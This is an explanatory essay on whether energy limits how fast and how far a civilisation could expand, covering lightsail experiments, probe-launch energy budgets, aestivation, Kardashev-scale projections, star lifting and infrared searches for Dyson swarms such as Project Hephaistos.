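Small sails have made more progress than the lasers. Students at Cornell University put a satellite called Alpha into orbit in December 2025. According to Centauri Dreams' *Holography*, the satellite released its free-flying sail as planned, and a photograph from the International Space Station suggested that the holograms on the sail worked in space. The test did not involve a laser.

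In the most relevant laboratory test so far, Norder, Keşkekler and Norte (2026) at Delft University of Technology made a silicon nitride mirror 200 nanometres thick and two millimetres wide, patterned with tiny holes that make it reflect strongly (*High-Power Laser Drives Motion in Ultra-thin Photonic Crystal Lightsails*). They hung it on thin tethers and shone a laser of up to 230 watts at it. The light pushed the mirror 1.75 micrometres in about 50 millionths of a second, about 10,000 times as far as earlier experiments had moved a comparable sail.

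The beam's intensity was 0.3 billion watts per square metre, about five times the intensity at the Sun's surface but only 3 per cent of what Starshot would need. Within milliseconds, heat bent the mirror more than the light had pushed it. In the team's simulations, a temperature difference of only about 8 °C between the mirror's centre and edge could make it buckle. They expect the problem to be considerably worse in space, because air helped cool the mirror in the laboratory.

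News reports have made the progress sound faster than it is. *Scientific breakthrough could slash interstellar travel to 20 years* (Greenwood, 2026) highlights a reflective sheet 60 millimetres wide, but the Delft group had made it before the laser test. The article also gives Starshot's speed as 15 per cent of light speed, which would make the trip take 29 years, not the 20 in the headline.

Norder and colleagues calculate that a larger version of their mirror, a sail 45 centimetres wide with a one-gram payload, would reach about 90 kilometres per second after five minutes in a 48-megawatt beam. Today's most powerful lasers of a suitable type produce about 300 kilowatts. At 90 kilometres per second, the probe could reach Mars in 29 days but would need about 14,500 years to reach Alpha Centauri.

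## Does energy limit how fast a civilisation could spread?

Energy would severely limit how fast a civilisation could spread with humanity's present power supply, but would hardly limit one with a finished swarm around its star. Armstrong and Sandberg calculated that such a swarm would need at most six hours to launch probes towards every galaxy within reach, if the probes were small enough. The probes would then travel for billions of years.

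Other things can also limit how fast a civilisation spreads. Probes take time to travel, and machines that land need time to copy themselves before they can launch more. Fuel and building material can also run out. Which of these limits a civilisation depends on how much power it has and how fast it tries to go.

### Six hours of a swarm's power

Armstrong and Sandberg start with the payload, a self-replicating machine, or replicator, that would land on a planet or asteroid and build what it needed there. They assume it would weigh 30 grams, including its AI and manipulator arms. Fixed launchers near the Sun, such as long electromagnetic tracks, would accelerate it.

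They consider three kinds of braking rocket and a probe without one. The probe without a rocket would rely on the expansion of the universe to slow down. Distant galaxies are moving away from its starting point, so its speed relative to the galaxies around it falls as it travels.

The expansion of the universe also puts some galaxies permanently out of reach. A probe launched at 50 per cent of light speed could reach galaxies that are now up to 4 billion light-years away. At 80 per cent the limit is 7.6 billion light-years, and at 99 per cent it is 13.3 billion. Armstrong and Sandberg estimate the number of bright galaxies within each distance and assume that two probes are sent to each galaxy, or 40 at the highest speed, because a collision with a dust grain is then more likely to destroy a probe.

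The fusion launch takes the most energy:

1.52 × 10^9 probes × 8.99 × 10^20 joules each = 1.37 × 10^30 joules

The swarm delivers a third of the Sun's output, and the launchers waste half of that:

3.8 × 10^26 watts × 1/3 × 1/2 = 6.3 × 10^25 watts

1.37 × 10^30 joules ÷ 6.3 × 10^25 watts ≈ 21,600 seconds, or 6 hours

| | Fission | Fusion | Antimatter | No rocket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass of each probe at launch | 35 t | 15 t | 5 kg | 1 kg |
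| Speed (share of light speed) | 50% | 80% | 99% | 99% |
| Galaxies reached | 116 million | 762 million | 4.1 billion | 4.1 billion |
| Probes launched | 231 million | 1.5 billion | 165 billion | 165 billion |
| Total energy (joules) | 1.1 × 10^29 | 1.4 × 10^30 | 5.3 × 10^29 | 9.1 × 10^28 |
| Time for the swarm to supply it | 30 minutes | 6 hours | 2.3 hours | 24 minutes |
| The same with 500-tonne replicators | 938 years | 11,400 years | 4,390 years | 754 years |
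| Years of human energy supply at the 2025 rate | 190 million | 2.3 billion | 880 million | 150 million |

The last row is for 30-gram replicators and excludes launcher losses. A single fission probe would carry 4.9 × 10^20 joules, about ten months of human energy supply. Humanity could perhaps supply the energy for one probe, or a few, but the full fusion launch would take all the energy humanity uses, at the 2025 rate, for over two billion years.

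Armstrong and Sandberg treat Freitas's 500-tonne replicator design as an upper limit. They scale up the mass of the whole probe in proportion, so each fusion probe would weigh 250 million tonnes. The launch times are still short compared with the journey.

For the large fission probes, however, fuel would run out long before energy did. Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that Mercury contains about 3 × 10^15 kilograms of uranium, which is plenty for the small probes. The large ones would need more than 40,000 times that amount, so 938 years is much too optimistic.

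### How much the six hours depend on the engine

Armstrong and Sandberg say the weakest parts of their design are the efficiency of the rockets and the amount of dust between galaxies. They assume a fusion exhaust speed of 8.4 per cent of light speed, compared with 3.3 per cent for Project Daedalus. If the exhaust were only as fast as that of Daedalus and their other assumptions stayed the same, a probe stopping a 30-gram payload from 80 per cent of light speed would weigh 6 billion tonnes. The whole launch would take the swarm about 275,000 years.

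Travelling more slowly solves most of this problem. With the same engine, a probe stopping from 50 per cent of light speed would weigh about 430 tonnes, and the launch would again take about six hours. However, the civilisation could reach only 116 million galaxies instead of 762 million. A poor engine therefore limits the speed of expansion much more than the ability to expand.

The antimatter figure also assumes that factories lose no energy making antimatter. Today's methods use more than 10 million times the energy they store. With those losses, the swarm would need over 185 years to make the fuel instead of a few minutes.

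Dust affects how many spare probes to send. If a probe has cross-section A and travels a distance d through space with ρ dangerous grains per unit volume, the number needed for one to arrive is about

R = exp(dAρ)

For the farthest galaxies at 99 per cent of light speed, Armstrong and Sandberg get 31 probes per galaxy and round it up to 40. Ten times as much dust would multiply the exponent in their formula by ten, giving about 7 × 10^14 probes per galaxy. They conclude that it would then be difficult to reach anything outside the Local Group, the small group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way. But even with that much dust, their formula gives only about three probes for a galaxy 390 million light-years away, far beyond the Local Group. The extra dust would therefore rule out the longest direct flights but still allow shorter ones.

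### When travel time takes over

Settling the Milky Way shows more clearly where energy stops limiting the speed of expansion. Suppose one swarm sends a one-tonne lander to each of the galaxy's roughly 250 billion stars, the farthest of which are about 75,000 light-years away. The probes brake with the Daedalus exhaust, and the swarm and launchers have the efficiencies Armstrong and Sandberg assume.

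| Speed (share of light speed) | Mass of each probe at launch | Time for the swarm to supply the energy | Trip to the farthest stars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.3 t | 24 seconds | 7.5 million years |
| 10% | 20 t | 10 hours | 750,000 years |
| 20% | 440 t | 37 days | 375,000 years |
| 30% | 11,000 t | 6 years | 250,000 years |
| 50% | 14 million t | 25,000 years | 150,000 years |
| 60% | 1.1 billion t | 3 million years | 125,000 years |

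Supplying the energy takes almost no time compared with the trip at speeds up to about 30 per cent of light speed. At 60 per cent, it takes far longer than the trip, and the probes together would have about four-fifths the mass of Mercury. A better engine or a lighter lander would raise the speed at which supplying the energy starts to take longer than the trip. With 30-gram payloads, the launch at 60 per cent would take about 90 years.

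A civilisation could power the slower launches with a small fraction of a complete swarm. Spreading the launch at 10 per cent of light speed over 7,500 years, or 1 per cent of the longest trip's duration, would take about 1.9 × 10^19 watts. That is a million times what humanity uses now, or 20 doublings of power use, but a twenty-millionth of the Sun's output. Energy would limit expansion during those 20 doublings, and about half of them would have to happen in space because waste heat limits how much power can be used on Earth.

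Replication time matters more if settlers travel in short hops. Suppose each group flies 10 light-years at 10 per cent of light speed, then spends 500 years making new ships, as Freitas's machine would. Each hop would take 600 years, and the frontier would advance at only 1.7 per cent of light speed. Crossing 75,000 light-years would take 4.5 million years, compared with 750,000 for travel alone. Armstrong and Sandberg avoid this delay by having one system launch probes directly to a very large number of others. Nearly every star is then two or three generations of replicators from the start, and travel takes up most of the time.

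### Models that leave energy out

Baum, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) sort humanity's possible futures into four classes in *Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization*. Civilisation could stay much as it is, suffer a catastrophe, undergo radical technological change or expand into space. Their graphs plot the size of civilisation against time, but the size axis has no units because they think the right measure depends partly on ethics.

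A civilisation expanding into space might grow exponentially at first, but it would probably eventually grow no faster than the cube of time. If it makes the best use of each region it occupies, it can grow only by occupying more space. Its territory is at most a sphere whose radius grows at a fixed maximum speed, and the volume of a sphere rises with the cube of its radius.

If a civilisation spreads at a constant speed in all directions, the volume it occupies grows by a fraction 3/t each year, where t is the number of years since it began spreading. After 176 years, this is slower than the 1.7 per cent a year at which today's energy supply grows. After a million years, the volume grows by 0.0003 per cent a year.

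Energy has a small part in the model. Baum and colleagues treat incoming sunlight as one of the limits on a civilisation that never leaves the Earth, and they mention swarms only in a footnote. They also say that launching every mission from the Earth could strain the planet's resources, so early colonies should launch the later missions. That is right for a civilisation that depends on the Earth, but one with a swarm could launch them all without help from its colonies.

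Researchers who model expanding alien civilisations choose or infer the speed of expansion without calculating the energy it would require. *Expanding cosmological civilizations on the back of an envelope* (Olson, 2018) describes civilisations that appear at random places and spread outwards in all directions at the same speed. Olson's earlier models also included how much matter each civilisation could use as fuel and how quickly it turned mass into waste radiation, but he dropped both because they hardly change what astronomers would expect to see.

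Olson's case for a single speed rests on energy, or at least on the resources needed to go faster. Starshot's designers aimed for 20 per cent of light speed, while reaching light speed would take infinite energy. He argues that somewhere between the two, the resources needed must rise so steeply that every advanced civilisation would settle on nearly the same practical limit.

Armstrong and Sandberg's probe masses rise steeply with speed. With fusion, a probe that stops from 80 per cent of light speed has to be nearly 700 times as heavy as one that stops from 50 per cent, and one that stops from 99 per cent about 60 billion times as heavy. Where the rise begins depends on the engine. With fission, going from 50 to 80 per cent makes the probe a million times as heavy, so civilisations with different engines could have quite different limits on how fast they spread.

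That matters because Olson's predictions are very sensitive to speed. If expanding civilisations are as common as he thinks is compatible with our existence, the average number that astronomers could see is

1/v³ − 1

where v is the expansion speed as a share of light speed. This gives 124 visible civilisations at 20 per cent of light speed, 7 at 50 per cent, about one at 80 per cent and 0.03 at 99 per cent. Fast expanders are hard to see because they arrive soon after their light does.

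Astronomers see no regions of the sky that aliens have visibly changed. Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021) conclude from this, in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, that any aliens who expand and make visible changes must expand very fast. In their model, such civilisations already control 40 to 50 per cent of the universe, and humanity might meet one in 200 million to 2 billion years.

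This is not independent evidence that a civilisation could supply the energy for fast travel. If no such aliens exist, the empty sky is not evidence about speed. Hanson and colleagues point out that if they do exist, the changes they make might be too subtle for astronomers to have noticed, in which case they could be expanding more slowly.

Ignoring launch energy seems justified for a civilisation that already has a swarm and sends probes across millions of light-years. *On the Likelihood of Observing Extragalactic Civilizations* (2020) argues that a civilisation stays at home only if everyone agrees to, because a single decision to launch one fast, self-replicating spacecraft is enough to start expansion. But the energy for even one launch is small only relative to a large power supply. Energy also affects how fast the probes travel, so choosing a speed involves an unstated assumption about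 engines.

### When energy decides a race

The question of how much a civilisation would spend on speed has a direct answer in Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*. He considers a civilisation that can turn matter into energy perfectly. It makes a fraction f of its resources into probes and uses the rest to launch them. The speed, as a share of light speed, is then

v = √(1 − f²)

Spending half the resources on energy allows 87 per cent of light speed, and reaching 99 per cent of light speed takes 86 per cent of the resources. These shares are large, but a civilisation can start small and use what it finds nearby. The resources it can collect grow with the cube of the distance it covers, so a small region around its home would supply enough to power launches across a far larger one.

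Beyond that, damage limits speed more than energy does. Interstellar protons deliver about 46,000 watts per square metre to a ship travelling at 87 per cent of light speed, and large dust grains can blow a probe apart.

A probe launched once at 50 per cent of light speed slows relative to the galaxies around it as the universe expands, so stopping to refuel would also help it travel farther. Sandberg reports that relaunching every billion years would extend its range by 86 per cent, which would multiply the volume it could reach by more than six.

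Energy matters when two groups compete. If they start at the same place and time with equal technology, the group with more resources can send faster probes to every target and win. In Sandberg's example, one group uses four-fifths of a solar system's resources to launch at 83 per cent of light speed towards a target 200 light-years away, and arrives after 240 years. A group with fewer resources that can manage only 55 per cent would take 361 years. If it first collects resources from nearby stars, it can arrive in 214 years, but it wins only if it spends between 7 and 40 years collecting.

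Rivals might also launch huge numbers of probes, each with a small chance of arriving first. Sandberg thinks the main ways expansion could consume a large share of a civilisation's resources are this kind of race and sending many spare probes through dangerous dust.

### The cost of delay

If energy is so plentiful, every year of waiting leaves a great deal of it unused. The philosopher Nick Bostrom tried to put a figure on this loss in *Astronomical Waste* (2003). He considered the Virgo Supercluster, a large region of galaxies that includes the Milky Way and contains about 10^13 stars. He assumed that computers around each star could do 10^42 operations a second and that simulating a human mind takes 10^17. The number of simulated people who could be alive at once is then

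10^13 × 10^42 ÷ 10^17 = 10^38

If each simulated mind lived for a century, 10^38 lives would be lost for every century of delay, or roughly 10^29 for every second. Bostrom also gave a lower estimate of about 10^14 lives a second, which leaves out simulated minds and assumes that each star would support 10 billion ordinary people.

The energy assumption is not extreme. Dividing the Sun's output by 10^42 operations per second gives 3.8 × 10^-16 joules per operation, around 130,000 times the physical minimum for erasing one bit of information at room temperature. The more doubtful assumptions are that computers can produce conscious minds and that failing to create people counts as a loss.

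Bostrom concluded that, for someone who wants to maximise the number of good lives, reducing the risk of extinction matters more than expanding quickly. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of 10 million years would lose less than 1 per cent of the total. Cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would therefore be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. According to EA Forum's *Astronomical waste*, later writers have mostly used Bostrom's phrase for what would be lost if expansion failed, not for what would be lost through delay.

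Starlight is also a small part of the energy in a star. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković calculate in *That is not dead which can eternal lie* that a star like the Sun turns only about 0.07 per cent of its mass into radiation over its lifetime. A civilisation that could convert the rest into energy, for example by using black holes, would lose little by letting the stars shine, but one that could use only starlight would permanently lose the energy they radiated during any delay.

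### The case for saving energy

Sandberg and colleagues argue that an advanced civilisation might do best to gather resources early and use them much later. Their argument depends on Landauer's principle, which says that erasing one bit of information takes at least

E = kT ln 2

joules, where T is the temperature of the surroundings in kelvins and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin. Computers can avoid most of this cost by running calculations in a way that they can reverse, but they must still erase bits to correct errors and clear memory. Colder surroundings make each erasure cheaper.

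The coldest surroundings available on a large scale will be the radiation left over from the early universe, which is now at about 2.7 K and cools as space expands. In about 1.4 × 10^12 years, a hundred times the present age of the universe, the radiation will fall below about 2.7 × 10^-30 K, the minimum temperature that the accelerating expansion sets for the surroundings. A joule could then erase about 10^30 times as many bits as it can today. On this calculation, the mass of the Earth, converted to energy and used then, would allow more computing than the mass of the whole observable universe would now.

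The practical gain is probably much smaller. Sandberg and colleagues note that below about 10^-8 K, quantum effects would cause most errors in stored bits, so further cooling would not help prevent them. They suggest that a civilisation might reasonably start using its energy at that point, about 270 billion years from now. By Landauer's formula, each joule could then erase about 270 million times as many bits as today.

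Sandberg and colleagues estimate that a civilisation working at that temperature with the resources of a whole supercluster would use about 10^10 watts, less than a thousandth of what humanity uses now. It would last 5.7 × 10^44 years, if ordinary matter survives that long.

Under the aestivation hypothesis, astronomers might see no aliens because civilisations expanded long ago and are waiting for the universe to cool. Aestivation is the summer equivalent of hibernation. The hypothesis requires civilisations to coordinate well enough that nobody uses the resources early, and to leave guards against newcomers. It also assumes that what they value depends on computing.

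Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, reply that waiting brings no such gain. They argue that Sandberg and colleagues wrongly assume a computer must send the entropy, or disorder, from erased bits into the background radiation, when it could send that entropy into other matter able to absorb it.

Suppose a civilisation has a hot object and a cold one. An engine running between them can power the erasure of bits and put the resulting entropy into the cold object until the two reach the same temperature. The number of bits it can erase depends on how much more entropy the objects can hold, which does not depend on the temperature of the sky. If the civilisation keeps both objects isolated, it can erase the same number of bits whether it starts now or in a trillion years.

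Sandberg and colleagues had mentioned that ordered systems could be used instead of energy to erase information, but they thought that making such systems would usually take work. Bennett and colleagues answer that such systems already exist, because the universe is full of things at different temperatures. Waiting would help only once a civilisation controlled all the matter it could reach and had brought it all to one temperature. Even then, they argue, it could trap some of the background radiation in boxes while the radiation was warm and use it as another reservoir, as long as it had spare matter for the boxes.

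Bennett and colleagues seem right about the thermodynamics, but their argument applies only to a civilisation that keeps its waste heat, and the swarms that engineers and physicists have proposed would radiate it into space. Bennett and colleagues accept that dumping entropy into today's relatively warm background sacrifices a possible later gain. This loss hardly matters for starlight, because stars shine whether or not anyone uses the light. For matter that a civilisation could store, the loss is a reason to build machines that keep their waste heat, or to wait.

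Neither side gives a reason to delay expansion. Sandberg and colleagues want civilisations to collect resources before they wait, because the accelerating expansion of the universe will isolate the Local Group within about 100 billion years. Bennett and colleagues think the cooling sky makes even matter with no useful energy left worth controlling, because that matter can serve as insulation.

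## Does a long-lived civilisation need anything like the Sun's output?

A long-lived civilisation probably doesn't need anything like the Sun's output if it only wants to survive. Harry (2026), in *Retaining Earth's Habitability Beyond the Life of the Sun*, calculates that fusion reactors burning the hydrogen and helium of the giant planets could replace all the sunlight that reaches the Earth for 9.1 quadrillion years, more than a million times as long as the Sun has left. The power required is about 9,100 times what humanity uses now but less than half a billionth of the Sun's output.

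The plan would be dangerous because the ageing Sun will swell and brighten, and people would have to block the Sun's light with a shade about 350,000 kilometres in radius. Harry accepts that life on Earth would die within hours if the shade failed. He also assumes that no energy is lost between the reactors and the Earth. Even if nine-tenths were lost, the fuel would last 900 trillion years.

A civilisation might still want far more power than survival takes. The Kardashev scale takes it for granted that it will.

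### Two kinds of growth

Haqq-Misra, Vidal and Profitiliotis (2025) argue in *Projections of Earth's technosphere: Luminosity and mass as limits to growth* that using more energy and occupying more space, which both seem to be part of moving up the Kardashev scale, are separate assumptions. Kardashev's interest in transmitters concerned only energy, but many later writers assumed that a civilisation with growing energy needs would also spread across the galaxy.

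A civilisation's reach and its power use can each grow without the other. People can already reach nearly every part of the Earth, though they use far less power than the planet receives from the Sun. Haqq-Misra, Vidal and Profitiliotis suspect that the expectation of endless exponential growth reflects the decades after 1950, when human activity expanded unusually fast.

### Ten versions of the next thousand years

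In *Projections of Earth's technosphere*, Haqq-Misra, Profitiliotis and Kopparapu (2024) tried to imagine the future without assuming a growth rate. They wanted examples of how a technological planet might look from far away, to help astronomers search for others.

The researchers began with three features of a future society. Resources could be scarce or plentiful, power could belong to one person, a few, everyone or no one, and the social structure could be hierarchical or not. That gives 16 combinations. They scored each pair of features from 0 to 3 for consistency and ruled out combinations with clashing pairs, such as rule by one person in a society without hierarchy. Three combinations remained.

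They did the same for five features of technology, including where in space most of it is and whether anyone plans its development. This cut 360 combinations to 11. Anthropic's AI model Claude drafted arguments for and against each pair, and the researchers corrected its mistakes and made the decisions. They then grouped similar cases, combined the two sets into ten scenarios and worked out the technology in each from its people's needs.

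| Scenario | Energy use a year (joules) | Average power (TW) | Extent of technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity today | 6 × 10^20 | 19 | Earth |
| Living with the Land | 3 × 10^19 | 1 | Earth |
| Restoration | 3 × 10^20 | 10 | Earth |
| Golden Age | 8 × 10^20 | 25 | Venus to Neptune |
| Ouroboros | 2 × 10^21 | 63 | Earth to Moon |
| Big Brother is Watching | 2 × 10^21 | 63 | Venus to Neptune |
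| Out of Eden | 2 × 10^21 | 63 | Mercury to the edge of the solar wind |
| Transhumanism | 3 × 10^21 | 95 | Venus to Kuiper Belt |
| Wild West | 8 × 10^21 | 250 | Earth to asteroid belt |
| Sword of Damocles | 2 × 10^22 | 630 | Venus to Kuiper Belt |
| Deus Ex Machina | 10^25 | 320,000 | Mercury to the edge of the solar wind |

Only the Deus Ex Machina scenario passes Sagan's Type 1.0, which is about 3 × 10^23 joules a year. Reaching its power use would take growth of just under 1 per cent a year for a thousand years, close to the rate Kardashev assumed. That is still less than a billionth of the Sun's output. Six scenarios extend at least as far as Neptune, and five of them stay below Type 1.0. In Golden Age, people have technology from Venus to Neptune and use only about a third more energy than today.

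These figures show that a civilisation could spread through the solar system without using much energy, but not that it is likely to. Haqq-Misra and colleagues assign no probabilities to the scenarios, so nine out of ten scenarios falling below Type 1.0 does not mean a 90 per cent chance of staying below it. Different starting questions, or a stricter score for consistency, would have produced a different list.

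Some of the study's assumptions also lower its figures. Every scenario has a living Earth and humans who have not evolved into another species, and their energy use is based on their needs. A population of machines with no fixed needs might use far more. The study also looks only a thousand years ahead. Power use would have to grow by 3.1 per cent every year to reach the Sun's output in that time, so the study was unlikely to produce a Type II civilisation whatever else it assumed. However, the researchers think that up to nine of the scenarios could last much longer than a thousand years, because their energy use does not have to keep rising.

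### A ceiling, not a forecast

Haqq-Misra, Vidal and Profitiliotis suggest treating the Kardashev scale as a luminosity limit, the most energy a civilisation can draw from starlight within the region of space it occupies. They gave each type a radius, added a Type IV for the whole observable universe, and drew a straight line on a logarithmic graph between Type I and Type IV:

E_max ≈ 10^13.4 × R^1.5

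Here E_max is the limit in joules a year and R is the radius of the region in metres. For the Earth's radius:

10^13.4 × (6.4 × 10^6)^1.5 ≈ 4 × 10^23 joules a year

Humanity uses about 0.15 per cent of that. Deus Ex Machina can draw on a much larger region and uses about four billionths of its limit.

The line marks the most that starlight could supply, and nothing in the formula implies that a civilisation will approach it. The Carnot limit also keeps a civilisation that lives on starlight somewhat below the line.

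The formula is only a rough guide to the ceiling, because the real limit does not rise smoothly with distance. At Mercury's distance from the Sun, the formula allows about 3.5 × 10^29 joules a year. A complete swarm there would catch all the Sun's light, 1.2 × 10^34 joules a year, or about 35,000 times as much. Expanding from Mercury's orbit to Neptune's would add almost no energy, since the region would still contain only one star.

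### Why a civilisation might use more anyway

The best reason to expect high power use is that energy is useful for almost anything, as Haqq-Misra, Vidal and Profitiliotis themselves accept. Cells, cities and spacefaring civilisations all need free energy, which is energy that can do work. A civilisation that wants more people, more computing or better defences can always use more of it. On this view, a civilisation that stops at 25 terawatts must have goals it can fully satisfy.

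A civilisation's power use might also reach the Sun's output if only a small part of it kept growing. Suppose nearly everyone were content with today's power use, and only a group using one gigawatt, about one part in 19,000 of the total, kept growing by 1 per cent a year. That group would reach the Sun's output in about 4,070 years, only about a thousand years later than the 3,080 it would take if all of humanity grew at that rate. To prevent this, everyone else would have to stop the group from growing, along with every later group that tried.

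This argument is strong if nobody can enforce a limit, but weaker if the majority controls the launch sites, the orbits or the supply of metals. A group using a gigawatt would be easy to outvote or outgun for its first thousand years, though a government would have to last a very long time to hold it back permanently. The argument also assumes that the group's descendants keep wanting more power through dozens of doublings. It gives good reason to doubt that low energy use would last by default, but it does not show that stellar power use is inevitable.

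### Can a civilisation use more than sunlight?

The Sun's output limits only a civilisation that lives on sunlight. The Sun's mass holds about 1,500 times as much energy as the Sun will radiate over its whole life.

One way to reach some of that energy is star lifting, which means removing matter from a star. Collectors could focus sunlight on a small patch of the Sun's surface until the gas there moved fast enough to escape. The least energy needed to lift one kilogram from the surface to a great distance is

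GM / R = (6.67 × 10^-11 × 1.99 × 10^30) / (6.96 × 10^8) ≈ 1.9 × 10^11 joules

where M and R are the Sun's mass and radius. This is about 3,000 times the energy needed to lift a kilogram clear of the Earth. If all the Sun's light went into lifting, with no losses, the greatest possible rate would be

3.83 × 10^26 watts ÷ 1.9 × 10^11 joules per kilogram ≈ 2 × 10^15 kilograms per second

At that rate, a civilisation could remove almost the mass of the Moon every year and the whole Sun in about 30 million years, although the Sun would dim as it shrank. Real methods would be slower. *Lazarus Stars* (Scoggins and Kipping, 2022) cites an estimate by the physicist Gregory Matloff that driving matter off with lasers would take a hundred times as much energy per kilogram. That would cut the maximum rate to about 2 × 10^13 kilograms per second.

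Fusing the hydrogen in one kilogram of solar gas into helium releases about 4.5 × 10^14 joules, more than 2,000 times the minimum energy needed to lift that gas from the Sun. If the Sun's entire output went into lifting gas at this minimum energy, fusion could therefore supply more than 2,000 times that output. Power use growing at 1 per cent a year would rise from the Sun's output to this level in less than 800 years, after only about 11 doublings.

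Haqq-Misra, Vidal and Profitiliotis place star lifting above the luminosity limit, but this results from their formula. They assign it between 0.2 and 20 per cent of the Sun's output, so sunlight could power the lifting. A civilisation would exceed the Sun's output only by using the lifted matter as fuel.

Vidal has suggested that some pairs of stars in which one pulls gas off the other might be living things or machines, called "stellivores". One estimate is that a typical neutron star of this kind would use 2.8 × 10^40 joules a year, enough to consume the Sun's entire mass in about six million years. Astronomers know of many such pairs and explain them as ordinary stars, and nobody has yet found a feature that would need another explanation.

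### Keeping the Sun going

Star lifting could also slow the Sun's ageing, because a lighter star burns its hydrogen more slowly. Scoggins and Kipping calculate that removing about 2 × 10^19 kilograms a year, or 2 per cent of the mass of Ceres, would keep the sunlight reaching the Earth constant. Removing this mass would use between 0.03 and 3 per cent of the Sun's output, depending on the method. The Sun would then burn hydrogen in its core for 16 to 20 billion years in total, instead of 10.

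In Harry's simulation, removing 5 × 10^19 kilograms a year lengthened this phase by only 0.4 billion years, a much smaller gain. The difference probably comes from the core. Scoggins and Kipping pieced together the Sun's future from models of ordinary stars of different masses, but they acknowledge that a star stripped of its outer layers would have more heavy elements in its core than one that had always been light. Harry simulated the removal directly, so his lifetime is probably more reliable. The gain for the Earth would be much larger, since it would stay in the zone where liquid water can exist until 9.2 billion years from now instead of 1.7 billion.

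Even the version that needs the least power would take about six billion times what humanity uses today. A civilisation that wanted to preserve its star would therefore need power close to a stellar scale, but one that only wanted to preserve its planet could use less. Scoggins and Kipping cite an estimate that using asteroids to move the Earth gradually outwards would take about 10^33 joules. Over a billion years, that averages about 3 × 10^16 watts, or 1,700 times human power use. This would work only until the Sun ran out of hydrogen in its core.

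### Waste heat from other galaxies

If civilisations often grew until they used most of their stars' light, astronomers should be able to see the waste heat. The most extensive search of galaxies used data from WISE, a NASA satellite that mapped the sky in infrared. In 2015 *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* reported on about 100,000 galaxies. None showed signs of a civilisation turning more than 85 per cent of the starlight into mid-infrared heat. A smaller study by James Annis in 1999 found no sign in 137 galaxies that anyone was using most of the light.

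These results are evidence against Type III civilisations that capture nearly all of their galaxy's starlight. They provide little evidence about whether a civilisation uses a tenth of a galaxy's stars, because natural dust also absorbs starlight and emits infrared. The longest wavelength WISE measured was 22 micrometres, where objects at about 130 K emit most strongly. A civilisation with radiators at 30 K would be much harder for WISE to detect, although it would need vastly larger radiators to get rid of the same heat.

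### Seven stars out of five million

Searches of nearby stars can pick up smaller structures. An earlier survey with the IRAS satellite covered 96 per cent of the sky and could have detected a complete sphere around a star like the Sun up to about 1,000 light-years away. It found at best a few doubtful candidates.

Project Hephaistos, based at Uppsala University in Sweden, searched for partial swarms. Suazo, Zackrisson and colleagues (*Project Hephaistos – II*, 2024) combined measurements of about five million stars within 1,000 light-years to find any that gave off more infrared light at 12 and 22 micrometres than a star alone would. After they removed young stars and other likely sources of dust, seven candidates remained, all of them M dwarfs, which are small, dim red stars. The extra infrared matched what a swarm at 100 to 275 K would give off if it caught 7 to 17 per cent of the starlight.

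Korn, Suazo and colleagues (2026), in *Project Hephaistos – III*, added three similar stars and confirmed that all ten are ordinary adult M dwarfs. This made the infrared excess harder to explain, because the dusty discs that could produce it usually surround young stars. But WISE blurs together anything within about 6 arcseconds at 12 micrometres and 12 arcseconds at 22 micrometres, so infrared from a dusty galaxy far behind a star could appear to come from the star.

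The first sign of this came soon after the candidates were announced, when *Background Contamination of the Project Hephaistos Dyson Spheres Candidates* (Ren, Garrett and Siemion, 2024) reported radio sources close to candidates A, B and G. Sharper radio images later showed that the source near G was the bright core of a distant galaxy, more than 5 arcseconds from the star.

The clearest test came from the James Webb Space Telescope, which observed candidates D and E in 2025. *Project Hephaistos – IV* (Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues, 2026) reports a galaxy about one second of arc from each star. At 15 micrometres, the star supplied only about 2 per cent of the light from candidate D and 10 per cent from candidate E. The expansion of the universe had stretched features in the spectra to longer wavelengths, so their sources lie far outside the Milky Way. A swarm with the fitted temperature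 would have been too close to its star for the telescope to separate the two.

Ren, Garrett and colleagues (2026), in *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates*, checked the others by comparing each star's position with the centre of the infrared light. The table combines their findings with the Webb results.

| Candidate | Fitted temperature | Share of starlight caught, if a swarm | Status in July 2026 |
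|---|---|---|---|
| A | 138 K | 8% | Probably a galaxy almost directly behind the star |
| B | 275 K | 7% | Strong evidence of a galaxy |
| C | 187 K | 14% | Strong evidence of a galaxy |
| D | 178 K | 16% | Galaxy, seen by Webb |
| E | 180 K | 8% | Galaxy, seen by Webb |
| F | 176 K | 17% | Unexplained |
| G | 100 K | 13% | Galaxy, seen by radio telescopes |
| H | 130 K | 10% | Ambiguous |
| I | 99 K | 15% | Unexplained |
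| J | 114 K | 6% | Ambiguous |

Candidates F and I remain unexplained, but that alone does not make them promising. Before the Webb results, Ren and colleagues had also found no clear sign of contamination for D and E, and both turned out to be galaxies. The lack of a radio source near F and I does little to rule out a galaxy, since Ren and colleagues found radio emission from only 12 of 144 known galaxies of the kind they suspect.

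Suazo and colleagues underestimated how often galaxies would line up with stars. They put the chance of a suitable galaxy lying close enough to any one star at about 12 in a million. They applied this only to the 200,000 stars that WISE had detected at both long wavelengths, which gives two or three false candidates. Zackrisson and colleagues point out that WISE may have detected some of those stars only because a galaxy behind them added light. Applying the same chance to all five million stars gives about 60, which is too high because the selection would have rejected many of them for other reasons. The true number should lie between these two estimates.

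The nearby searches are good evidence that nearly complete warm swarms are rare around stars in this part of the galaxy. Limits on partial swarms are much weaker, because dust and background galaxies can imitate them and strict filters might reject a real one. If technological civilisations are common, few can have built nearly complete warm swarms, but if they are very rare, the searches provide almost no evidence about how much energy a typical one would use.

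They also provide no evidence about civilisations like those in the ten scenarios. Even Deus Ex Machina would catch less than a billionth of its star's light, whereas the smallest share fitted to any Hephaistos candidate was 6 per cent. A civilisation using that little energy could last for billions of years around one of the nearest stars without any of these searches detecting it.
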